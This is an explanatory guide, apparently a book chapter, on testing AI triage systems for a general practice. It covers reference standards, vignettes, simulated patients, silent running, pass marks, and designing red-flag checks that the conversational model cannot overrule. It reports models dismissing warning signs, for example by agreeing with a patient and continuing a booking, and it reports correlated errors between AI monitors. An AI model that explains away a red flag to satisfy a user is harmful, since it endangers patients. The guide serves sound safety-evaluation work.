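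An AI system's test results depend on what it is compared with. Dora, an automated telephone assistant made by the British company Ufonia, calls patients after cataract surgery, asks about five symptoms, and either clears them or recommends that a clinician review them. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Dora at two British teaching hospitals. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) states that 10 patients whom Dora had cleared in that study needed an unexpected change in treatment at their hospital visit. The clinician supervising the calls had also cleared all 10. Dora therefore missed 10 patients when compared with an eye examination, but on these 10 it did no worse than a clinician relying on the same call.

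The practice probably doesn't know its staff's triage error rate. To measure it, two GPs could each re-sort 500 past requests without seeing what staff decided, then settle their disagreements by discussion. The baseline is the share of requests that staff rated less urgent than the GPs did. An error rate from another service's nurses would be a poor substitute, because services differ in their patients and in what they count as an error.

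Many studies skip this step and treat a nurse's decision as the correct answer. A tool then cannot score higher than the nurse, because these studies count it as wrong when it correctly disagrees with the nurse and as right when it repeats the nurse's mistakes.

### Written cases

A written case, or vignette, describes a patient and gives the agreed disposition. With vignettes, the practice can test the system on as many emergencies as it likes, which it could never do with real low-risk requests.

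*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, shows both the value of written cases and the problems with them. Its 60 cases came from 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as blood results added. Three physicians independently classified the urgency of every case before agreeing on an answer. Half the cases had one correct level of urgency, and half had two acceptable levels. ChatGPT Health's results on the cases with one correct answer varied greatly with urgency.

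| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The alarming figure in the last row rests on two scenarios. The tool under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested separately as "classic" emergencies. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the case included measurements, and in several of them the tool called the patient's stable vital signs or kidney function reassuring. A practice that lets its system read test results should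 therefore test it on cases in which some results are normal but the patient is still in danger.

The first row matters more for minor complaints. A viral sore throat was one of four scenarios that needed only home care. Given just the symptoms and history, which is roughly what an online form provides, the tool gave the correct advice in 3 of 64 replies across all four scenarios, so it was right about the sore throat at most 3 times in 16. A system like that would be safe for patients with sore throats but would send nearly all of them to a doctor.

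Written cases also make it easy to change one detail and leave the rest alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message contained an "anchoring" remark that might sway the judgement. In cases with two acceptable triage levels, the share of replies that shifted was 3.3 per cent without the remark and 13.3 per cent with it. They found no significant effect of race or gender, but had too few errors to rule out a large one. For under-triage of Black patients, the odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds could have been anywhere from about half as high to more than seven times as high.

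The practice should write its own answers as well as its own cases. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* lists both the emergency department and a doctor within 24 to 48 hours as acceptable answers for a patient who has had two short spells of numbness in one arm, which may warn of a stroke. The better choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient by the next day, so two practices 20 miles apart could have different right answers.

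### The dispute over the test's format

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that people do not use health chatbots this way. They tested six general-purpose models on the basic version of the 60 cases, but did not test ChatGPT Health.

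On the four emergency cases behind the 52 per cent figure, the six models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time in the original format. The rate rose to 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with one letter.

All the free-text errors were replies that the scorers placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. For ketoacidosis, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scorers had to turn this conditional plan into a single letter. About 60 per cent of all free-text replies were similarly conditional.

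An earlier experiment by the same group suggested the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 free-text replies, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 25 free-text replies and 4 letter-choice replies, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that format rather than capability caused the failures. They now claim only that format affects the measured rate, because their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

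Format does not seem to explain the whole result. In the original format, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in 12 of 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 variations. The correct triage is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues read that patient's measurements as a sign of impending respiratory failure, but the physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma cases required the emergency department. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases on a product built for physicians and got a more cautious result.

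The practice should test the finished product through the form that patients will fill in. A realistic test would make the system choose from a fixed list of dispositions, as it must in use, and let it ask the questions that the protocol requires. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance so that a system can ask questions before it decides.

### Simulated patients

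A simulated patient reveals facts only when asked, so testing with one shows whether the system asks every required question, understands the replies and stops when it should. Language models can play the patient, as in the flowchart study, and so can actors, as in the AMIE study by Vedadi and colleagues.

Wanten and colleagues used this method to prepare a Dutch version of Dora. A bilingual clinician acted out 12 scripted recoveries from surgery, once in Dutch and once in English. Dora detected redness, pain, floaters (drifting specks in the vision) and flashing lights correctly every time. It failed to capture an answer about reduced vision once in each language. The team then recruited volunteers to try Dora with regional accents and different phrasings.

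Another fault appeared with real patients. Dora missed new floaters in two of the six patients who reported them one week after surgery. It did not register their first answer, so it asked again, as designed, and both patients then said no. Unlike a scripted patient, who gives the same answer twice, a real patient may lose patience or decide that the floaters were nothing.

The practice's own sheets have this weakness. They stop the system when an answer is still unclear after one repeat, but these patients' second answers were clear. The practice could fix this by sending the case to staff whenever a patient gives an unclear reply to a safety question and then says "no". It should then write simulated patients who contradict themselves, answer a different question, or mention chest pain only at the end.

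### Past requests

The practice has thousands of real messages and can often find out what happened to the people who sent them. Replaying one month's 10,000 requests is the best way to measure how often the system accepts a request that belongs to staff. Of these, 8,000 match no sheet, so the test includes many cases where that error could occur. Whoever runs the test must give the system only what the record contained when each message arrived. Including a later note about a heart attack, for example, would make the system seem better at recognising emergencies than it is.

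However, past requests do not show how patients would have answered questions nobody asked them, such as whether they had fainted. Outcomes can also mislead, because a patient's recovery after same-day treatment does not prove that she could have waited two weeks. Past requests are therefore a good test of which cases the system accepts, but a weak test of its dispositions.

### Silent running

In silent running, real patients answer the system's questions and the practice records what the system decides, while staff handle every request as before. Staff should not see the system's decisions, because they might copy them. The method duplicates some work, and patients may find it odd to answer the same questions twice.

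The Dutch Dora study came close to this design. Wanten and colleagues, some of whom work for Ufonia, recruited patients after uncomplicated cataract surgery at one hospital in Maastricht and analysed 105 of them. Dora called them one week and four weeks after surgery. Patients also received usual care, normally a telephone consultation after the first week and a hospital visit after the fourth. The clinicians who made the usual calls did not know the results of Dora's calls.

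At one week, the researchers could compare the two kinds of call for 87 patients. The clinicians found a potential concern in one patient, and Dora flagged that patient too. Its sensitivity was 100 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 to 100 per cent because there was only one such case. Dora also flagged 50 patients about whom the clinicians had no concerns, for a specificity of 42 per cent. It cleared the other 36, so about four in ten of the clinicians' calls might have been unnecessary.

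A clinician who listened to recordings of Dora's first-week calls judged the patients quite differently from the clinicians who rang them. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the listener saw a potential concern in 44 of 100 patients. The listener could not ask follow-up questions, whereas a clinician on the phone can find out within seconds that a "red eye" has been getting better. Measured against the listener's judgements, Dora's specificity was 79 per cent. Dora's precision on the same calls is fairly high or very low, depending on which clinician's judgement is used as the reference.

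At four weeks, 98 patients had a call and then a hospital visit, which showed that four of them needed an unexpected change in care. Dora had missed all four, and so had the clinician who reviewed its recordings. Three had no symptoms but had inflammatory cells in the eye, which are visible only with a slit lamp, and one of these three also had a leftover fragment of lens. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye. Dora seems a reasonable substitute for a telephone call in this group, but neither can replace the examination.

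The British study was larger, with 225 recruits, and Dora called patients about three to four weeks after surgery. Measured against the supervising specialist's assessment, Dora had a sensitivity of 93.75 per cent and a specificity of 86.3 per cent, which corresponds to missing 4 of 64 patients who needed further management. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review, describes this kind of telephone follow-up as the best-supported use of AI after cataract surgery but does not support replacing visits everywhere.

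These patients had all had the same operation, and Dora asked them about the same five symptoms. The studies are therefore useful evidence for the practice's blood-pressure follow-ups, where the questions are also few and fixed, but much weaker evidence for sorting sore throats, where the reason for contact is uncertain.

### Four studies of triage with real patients

There is little evidence from real patients on AI triage in primary care. A systematic review by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (October 2026), included only studies that enrolled real patients and collected results as they went. They screened 1,428 titles and abstracts and found four eligible studies. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. None used machine learning or generative AI, so the results may not apply to a practice that uses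 a language model.

Three research teams compared a tool's advice with a clinician's: Liu, Kaila and colleagues (2024) in Finland; Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021) in Canada; and Verzantvoort and colleagues (2018) in the Netherlands. Judson, Odisho and colleagues (2020) in the United States tested a Covid-19 tool that patients reached through their online health record.

| Study | Patients compared | Source of the correct answer | Safe triage | Under-triage |
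|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kaila and colleagues | 877 at walk-in health centres | Nurse | 97.6% | 17.2% |
| Chan and colleagues | 300 in primary care and 281 in emergency departments | Physician | 85% in primary care | 2% in both settings together |
| Verzantvoort and colleagues | 126 of 4,456 app users | Nurse on the telephone | 81% | 11% |
| Judson and colleagues | 1,129 sessions | Emergency visit within 48 hours | No overall figure | 2 of 16 emergency visits |

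The Finnish figures for safe (97.6 per cent) and under-triaged (17.2 per cent) assessments overlap because the researchers counted most under-triaged assessments as safe. Of the 877 assessments, the tool chose the nurse's level of urgency in 471, a more urgent level in 255 and a less urgent one in 151 (17.2 per cent). The researchers called an assessment unsafe only if the nurse wanted urgent care and the tool advised non-urgent care or self-care, which happened 21 times. They counted the other 856 (97.6 per cent) as safe, including 130 that were under-triaged. They reviewed the 21 unsafe assessments individually and concluded that none had compromised a patient's safety.

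The Finnish definition of safety is defensible for a tool whose main danger is a missed emergency. It would suit the invented practice badly, because most of the patients it leaves to the system are not urgent. If a nurse would book a routine blood-pressure check and the system instead tells the patient to look after himself at home, that would count as safe under this definition, even though it is the main thing that can go wrong in a follow-up service.

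The other studies used different definitions. Chan and colleagues counted under-triage only if it could have caused harm, which helps to explain their 2 per cent. Their tool caught all 10 emergencies in the study, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 69 per cent. The Dutch app's 11 per cent is a share of everyone compared, and the app missed 16 per cent of the people whom the nurse would have told to call a doctor. Judson and colleagues did not rely on a clinician's opinion, but the tool's advice may have influenced whether patients went to the emergency department, so someone who wrongly stayed at home because of the tool would count as a success.

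Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies that used a clinician's answer, which had 1,303 patients in total. They estimated the rate of safe triage at 0.908, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.319 to 0.995, so the true average could be anywhere from a third of patients to nearly all of them. The interval is this wide because results varied a great deal between studies and because, with only three studies, the method multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 rather than the usual 1.96. Applying the usual multiplier to the same standard error would give an interval from roughly 0.71 to 0.975, which is still too wide to guide a practice.

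Alamoudi and colleagues' interval for under-triage initially ran from 0 to 92 per cent. When they recalculated it using the same dividing line for every tool, between seeing a professional and self-care, the estimate was 5.9 per cent, with an interval of 0.8 to 32.6 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement between the tools came from different definitions of under-triage.

None of the four studies assessed adverse events, so it means little that none reported a serious one caused by the tool. None compared accuracy between groups of patients either, although three recorded age and sex, and one of those also recorded ethnicity and type of insurance. The Finnish researchers collected no patient demographics, so nobody can tell whether their 97.6 per cent figure holds for people over 80.

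The invented practice can do better with little extra work, since it knows its patients' ages and which of them need an interpreter. It currently sends staff every message written through an interpreter. During silent running, the system can sort these messages too without affecting anyone, and the results will show whether the practice can safely lift that restriction.

### Live use under prior review

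Silent running can't show how patients will respond to the system's decisions. They may misunderstand the message, miss the appointment, or ignore the advice to see a pharmacist. To find out, the practice has to use the decisions, with a clinician approving each one first. At one minute per approval, the 2,000 requests a month it wants to delegate would take about 33 hours of clinician time.

Dora works under a similar check in the NHS. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Dora asks its questions in a fixed order, a fixed algorithm recommends a pass or fail, and a clinician reviews the recommendation. A planned trial will let a language model hold the conversation in several languages while keeping the algorithm and the clinician's review. This sensibly limits what changes, but the earlier accuracy figures will not cover the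 new conversations.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used much tighter supervision when testing AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and had to interrupt if anyone was at risk of self-harm or harm from others, if the chat caused serious distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician corrected any mistakes with the patient.

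A hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and no physician had to stop a chat. Physicians added something three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and first on the list for 55. Doctors who did not know the source of the management plans rated AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinic's, but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's plans.

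The result is encouraging for history-taking, but AMIE did no triage. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be about 3 per cent.

Two more patients had to leave the study during the chat because their real concern, pregnancy for one and mental health for the other, was not the reason the clinic had recorded for the visit. So even a request that staff have already labelled may belong to a different protocol. The researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies were too slow. Under the practice's rules, a change like that would end the test, and the new version would have to start again.

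The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary in advance. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read either. In a practice where approval takes one click, a clinician without time to read them might still approve the booking. The practice can check for this by planting deliberate errors among the decisions awaiting approval. If reviewers approve those errors, a low correction rate is little evidence that the system is accurate.

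### A pass mark for the practice

The partners set the pass mark and define under-triage before the first test, so that someone keen to go ahead can't later choose a definition that makes the results look better. The Finnish figures show how much the definition can change the result. The partners count as under-triage any disposition less urgent than the one two GPs agree on, including self-care for a patient who needed a routine appointment, and any booking after the latest safe date.

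The numbers below are only illustrative. They assume that the GPs have already measured the staff's error rate on the same kinds of request.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | 200 cases, of which 100 contain a red flag | The system sends all 100 red-flag cases to staff. |
| Simulated patients | 100 scripted conversations | It asks every required question and never offers a disposition that is not on the sheet. |
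| Past requests | One month's 10,000 requests | It accepts no more than 8 of the 8,000 that belong to staff, and none from a patient who needed care that day. |
| Silent running | Two months, with about 2,800 follow-ups and 1,200 minor complaints | It gives no routine disposition to anyone who needed care that day. It under-triages no more often than staff do, for follow-ups and minor complaints separately. It settles at least half of the requests without staff. |
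| Live use under prior review | One month, with 20 planted errors | Clinicians catch at least 18 of the planted errors and need to correct no more than 1 per cent of the system's own decisions. |

The limit of 8 in the third row allows an error rate of 0.1 per cent. The system must also settle half of the requests, because otherwise it could pass every safety test by sending everyone to staff.

If one minor complaint in 200 turns out to be urgent, the practice will see only six such cases in two months of silent running, fewer than the ten in the Canadian study. It therefore relies on the written cases for most of its evidence about red flags, and it will have to keep looking for rare errors after the system goes live.

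The two kinds of request can pass separately. If the system meets every mark for follow-ups but under-triages sore throats more often than the nurses do, the practice can delegate follow-ups and keep triaging sore throats itself. When the supplier fixes a fault, the new version starts again from the first test with new written cases, because a system adjusted to pass the old cases will probably pass them even if it would fail on others.

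## Detecting red flags

To pass its first test, the practice's system must send all 100 written red-flag cases to staff. Clinicians have to decide what counts as a red flag before anyone can write those cases. The software then needs a reliable way to detect red flags in whatever a patient types.

### Drawing up the list

Guidelines rarely contain a list of red flags that software can use directly. They recommend what to do for a kind of patient, often within a time limit, and clinicians have to translate that into symptoms a patient can report. For a suspected mini-stroke, for example, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* quotes NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, as recommending that a specialist see the patient within 24 hours. That rules out both waiting at home and waiting weeks for an appointment. NICE also recommends an urgent referral for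 unexplained blood in the urine at 45 or over, but there "urgent" means within two weeks. The practice's list should therefore give the time limit instead of the word "urgent".

The same guidance shows which reassuring details to disregard. Clinicians must not use a low risk score to delay referral after a suspected mini-stroke, and blood in the urine still needs investigation after it has stopped. Patients often add "it's gone now", so the list should mark which symptoms still count after they stop.

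To list the red flags for a sore throat, the GP who leads on urgent care starts with the dangerous illnesses that can look like a sore throat, then works out which of their signs a patient could notice at home. Her list, like the protocol sheets, is only an example.

| Red flag | What it may indicate | How the system finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble breathing, or noisy breathing | Swelling that is closing the airway | It asks |
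| Inability to swallow fluids, or drooling | Airway swelling, an abscess or dehydration | It asks |
| A medicine that can suppress white blood cells, such as carbimazole, clozapine or chemotherapy | A dangerous loss of resistance to infection | It asks, and checks the record |
| A muffled voice, or a mouth that won't open fully | An abscess beside the tonsil | The patient volunteers it |
| Severe pain or swelling on one side of the throat or neck | An abscess | The patient volunteers it |
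| Stiff neck, severe headache, or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure | Meningitis | The patient volunteers it |
| Confusion, fainting, unusual drowsiness, or blotchy or blue skin | Sepsis | The patient volunteers it |
| Swelling of the lips, face or tongue | A severe allergic reaction | The patient volunteers it |
| Tightness in the throat during exertion | Angina or a heart attack | The patient volunteers it |

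The system should ask about a flag if patients are unlikely to mention it unprompted. Few people who take carbimazole for an overactive thyroid would think to mention it when they report a sore throat. Asking about all nine flags would be safer in principle, but a long questionnaire encourages people to click "no" until it ends. A cautious GP might still add a question about a muffled voice, since nobody hears the patient speak when they fill in an online form.

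### Red flags in a booking request

A patient can also mention a red flag when the system isn't due to ask a clinical question. Suppose the man with the new blood-pressure tablet writes again on Tuesday: "Could I come later on Thursday? I've felt sick and light-headed in the mornings since I started the tablet." The system can move his appointment without asking about his health, but if the tablet is a thiazide, a common type of blood-pressure drug, his symptoms may mean that his blood sodium has fallen dangerously low. His answers on Monday don't help, because nobody asked him about nausea.

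*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a router for messages from patients who have left hospital. It sends life-threatening symptoms to a clinician, routine questions to a language model, and administrative requests such as scheduling to non-clinical staff or systems. The man's message contains both a scheduling request and a symptom. If a router gives each message only one label and labels his "scheduling", no clinician will see the symptom. The practice's software should therefore check for red flags before it classifies the request.

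### A check that the conversation cannot overrule

The practice runs this check separately from the language model that talks to patients.

1. Every message goes through the check first, including replies to a booking confirmation.
2. If the check finds a red flag, the booking software locks the request. The system can't book, move or cancel anything, and any existing appointment stays in place.
3. The patient receives fixed advice that a clinician wrote, and the case goes to a member of staff.
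4. Only staff can remove the lock. The conversational model has no permission to do so, whatever the patient says next.
5. If the check crashes or takes too long, the software treats the message as flagged.

A patient whose symptom has been flagged may reply that it was probably nothing, and a model trained to be helpful may agree and continue booking. Models can also dismiss a warning sign without prompting from the patient. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the tool identified an asthma patient's rise in carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and advised care within 24 to 48 hours.

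Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models emergency triage conversations in instalments and asked for an urgency level after each one. The models largely settled on a level after the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint, and deleting later turns made almost no difference. When the models could choose when to decide, the best scored 0.295 for agreement with the correct urgency (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while three clinicians scored about 0.9 on the same 50 conversations. Language models had written most of the conversations, since privacy rules make real ones hard to get, but results were similar on a smaller set written by clinicians.

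The models did extract information from the later turns. When asked only to list red flags, two of them agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases. It therefore makes sense to have a model look for flags and use a fixed rule to decide what happens next. But the same two models also agreed on an average of 1.8 red flags in the least urgent cases, so a rule that stops at any flag will stop many patients who have no urgent problem.

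The conversational model should still be able to raise red flags that the initial check missed. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India in which a message that passes the initial check can still trigger escalation while the model is composing its answer.

The check also needs the earlier messages in a conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of a mental health chatbot who set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. Later messages in that code did not trigger the separate safety classifier because they contained nothing explicit, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave the user crisis contacts.

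### Three kinds of detector

A keyword rule searches for listed words or phrases, such as "chest pain". A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each message a risk score. In a language-model check, a general model is given the message and written instructions, and outputs whether the message contains a red flag. Because these methods work differently, they are likely to make different mistakes.

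| Message | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Language-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No chest pain, just my usual review" | Raises a false alarm, unless a rule covers "no" | May raise a false alarm, because the wording resembles real reports | Probably gets it right |
| "It's like someone sitting on my chest" | Misses it | Catches it if the training examples included similar phrases | Probably catches it, but may explain it away |
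| A message that mixes Hindi and English | Misses it, unless staff have added the Hindi terms | Depends on the languages in its training data | Varies with the language |
| "Can I move my slot? My husband has chest pain" | Stops the booking, but points staff to the wrong patient | Probably does the same | May dismiss it because the patient is well |

In the last example the booking should stop, and someone should find out who is ill.

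Jha and colleagues' chatbot uses keyword rules to detect explicit emergencies and matches messages by meaning to detect symptoms that patients describe indirectly or in mixed languages. The rules depend on the stage of pregnancy, so a severe headache with vision changes counts as a crisis during pregnancy, when it may signal pre-eclampsia, but as a same-day case after the birth. On 150 test messages, the system caught 78 of the 90 that needed urgent care (86.7 per cent) and raised false alarms on 9 of the other 60 (15 per cent). It caught 95.6 per cent of immediate emergencies but only 77.8 per cent of those needing same-day care. The practice should also expect more misses among same-day cases, because milder symptoms look more like ordinary requests.

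Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, compared a simple classifier with a language model on searches from a Czech cancer centre's website. They used software that turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have similar meanings. They paired harmless and urgent searches on the same topic, subtracted the harmless search's numbers from the urgent one's, and averaged the differences. This average gives a direction that represents urgency, and new searches score higher the further they lie in that direction.

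The classifier missed none of 28 emergencies, while a language model built for safety checks missed 8. But the classifier also flagged 19.5 per cent of 133 harmless searches, and the language model flagged none. The language model missed 12 emergencies when the researchers let it reason for longer. Another language model had labelled these searches, but results were similar on nine emergencies labelled by oncologists. Because the test included only 28 emergencies, the classifier's true miss rate could still be about 10 per cent.

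General chatbots also miss warning signs. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 44 of 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 and Grok 4.1 in 34. The chatbots were answering patients, and might do better if they only had to look for warning signs.

Details that should be irrelevant can also stop a safeguard from appearing. Ramaswamy and colleagues described to ChatGPT Health a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood results.

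Developers often combine detection methods. *ECHO* (2026), a health assistant, applies keyword rules first and passes only the remaining messages to a classifier, so a rule can stop a message by itself. *CLARITY* (2025) feeds critical words, other word patterns and a language model's output into one classifier, which produces a single score. This may be more accurate overall, but other evidence can outweigh a critical word. For "can't breathe", the practice should treat a keyword match as enough on its own, even though this will cause false alarms.

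### Choosing the threshold

A classifier gives a score, and the practice decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms.

If 50 of the practice's 10,000 monthly requests are truly urgent, a check with 95 per cent sensitivity catches 47.5 of them on average and misses 2.5. With 90 per cent specificity, it also raises false alarms on 10 per cent of the other 9,950 requests, or 995. Under 5 per cent of the roughly 1,042 alerts are therefore real.

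If the practice lowers the threshold until sensitivity reaches 99 per cent, specificity might fall to 80 per cent. At those rates, the check would miss one urgent patient every two months but raise 1,990 false alarms a month. Applying the published results to the same 10,000 requests gives a rough estimate of how real detectors might perform.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent requests missed per month | False alarms per month | Share of alerts that are real |
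|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95% | 90% | 2.5 | 995 | 4.6% |
| Lower threshold | 99% | 80% | 0.5 | 1,990 | 2.4% |
| Jha and colleagues, rules and matching by meaning | 86.7% | 85% | 6.7 | About 1,490 | 2.8% |
| Řeháček and colleagues, classifier | 100% | 80.5% | 0, but perhaps 5 | About 1,940 | 2.5% |
| Řeháček and colleagues, language model | 71.4% | 100% | 14.3 | 0, but perhaps 220 | Possibly as low as 14% |

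In Jha and colleagues' own test, nearly 90 per cent of alerts were correct, compared with 2.8 per cent here, because 90 of its 150 messages were urgent. A supplier can honestly quote the 90 per cent figure, so the practice should ask how many of the test cases were urgent.

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 995 false alarms a month and catches two more patients. At two minutes per alert, that is about 17 hours of staff time for each additional patient. This time is well spent on catching a heart attack, but not an earache that could have waited until tomorrow. The practice can therefore use different thresholds for the two. Řeháček and colleagues use two cut-offs, one for emergencies and a lower one for patients who need to contact a doctor. Similarly, a very high score could prompt an immediate call, while a moderate score could put the message on a list that a nurse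 reads that day.

The partners could reasonably set a lower alert threshold for the 2,000 delegated requests than for the 8,000 that staff already read. Among the requests staff read, a false alarm only moves a message up the queue, and staff will still see an urgent message that the check missed, though perhaps too late. If the check misses an urgent message among the delegated requests, nobody reads it before the system acts on it. At 80 per cent specificity, the lower threshold would send about 400 harmless requests a month back to staff, reducing the saving from delegation by a fifth.

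### Alert fatigue

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond to them more slowly or stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Practice staff would see about 50 alerts every working day at the higher threshold and nearly 100 at the lower one, with about two or three real ones in either case. A nurse who has dismissed 40 alerts in a row may not read the next one properly, so even a highly sensitive check may not help the patient.

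Stamatis and colleagues' audit shows how quickly false alarms can exceed what clinicians can review. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot they studied. They used a language model to screen 10,000 chats from September 2025 for suicide risk or self-harm, running it four times on each chat. Clinicians then reviewed the 276 chats that the model had flagged at least once and the chatbot's own safety classifier had missed. They found a real concern in 45 of them, or 16 per cent.

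The researchers reported that clinicians could not sustain this workload. For another 10,000 chats from December, they sent a chat for review only if the language model had flagged it in at least three of four checks. This left clinicians with 68 chats to review, of which 35 (51 per cent) were real cases. The change seems to have done little harm, since the researchers found no case among 318 September chats flagged only once or twice where a person at risk had received no crisis information. Those 318 were more than half of the chats the model had flagged in September, so a language-model check can easily give different answers to the same text.

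The audit measured workload but did not test whether tired reviewers miss more emergencies. The practice can test that by planting invented emergencies in the alert list, as it plants errors during prior review.

### Why a second check helps less than it seems

Adding a second check can reduce missed emergencies if the booking stops whenever either check raises an alarm. If each check misses 5 per cent of urgent requests, the share that both miss is 5 per cent multiplied by the fraction of the first check's misses that the second also misses.

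- If their errors are independent, the second check misses 5 per cent of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.
- If the second check misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent.

With 50 urgent requests a month, that is the difference between missing 1.5 patients a year and missing 15. Using two checks also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless requests and those errors are independent, the pair flags 19 per cent, or about 1,890 a month. In a bad case, the practice gets nearly twice as many alerts but still misses half the patients it missed before.

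If both checks are language models, their errors are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Replacing both checks with more accurate models could therefore reduce the benefit of having two.

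These figures do not measure how often a second red-flag check would miss a red flag that the first one missed, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Srirag and colleagues' triage study is closer to the practice's problem, and its models also agreed with each other more than with the correct urgency.

A majority vote among models does not solve the problem of missed red flags. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A vote on red flags could likewise discard the only correct alarm.

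A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. In Stamatis and colleagues' audit, the safety classifier missed 80 chats that clinicians confirmed as real concerns, but the conversational model had given crisis contacts in 77 of them. That is encouraging, but the 80 include only chats that a third model had flagged, so they leave out any concerns that all three missed. The practice's existing safety questions, which patients answer themselves, are a good candidate for a different kind of check.

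The practice can also measure how often both checks miss the same emergency. With 1,000 written emergencies, a first check that misses 5 per cent will miss about 50, and running the second check on those 50 shows how many it catches. The practice's current test set contains only 100 red-flag cases, so the first check would miss about five, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

### When symptoms get worse later

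Even a perfect red-flag check can detect only the problems a patient has at the time of writing. An ordinary sore throat on Monday may become an abscess by Thursday. Every routine disposition therefore needs safety-net advice on what to watch for, how long to wait and where to go.

Chatbots often give incomplete advice. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the advice was complete in 44 of 60 responses from ChatGPT, 38 of 60 from Gemini and 30 of 60 from Doubao. A clinician should write the practice's advice in advance, and the system should send it word for word. For a sore throat, it might read: "Call 999 if you struggle to breathe or can't swallow your saliva. Contact us the same day if you get worse, or after a week if you are no better." The text also needs translating into patients' languages. Jha and colleagues wrote their emergency messages only in English, so women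 who asked in Hindi or Assamese got an English reply.

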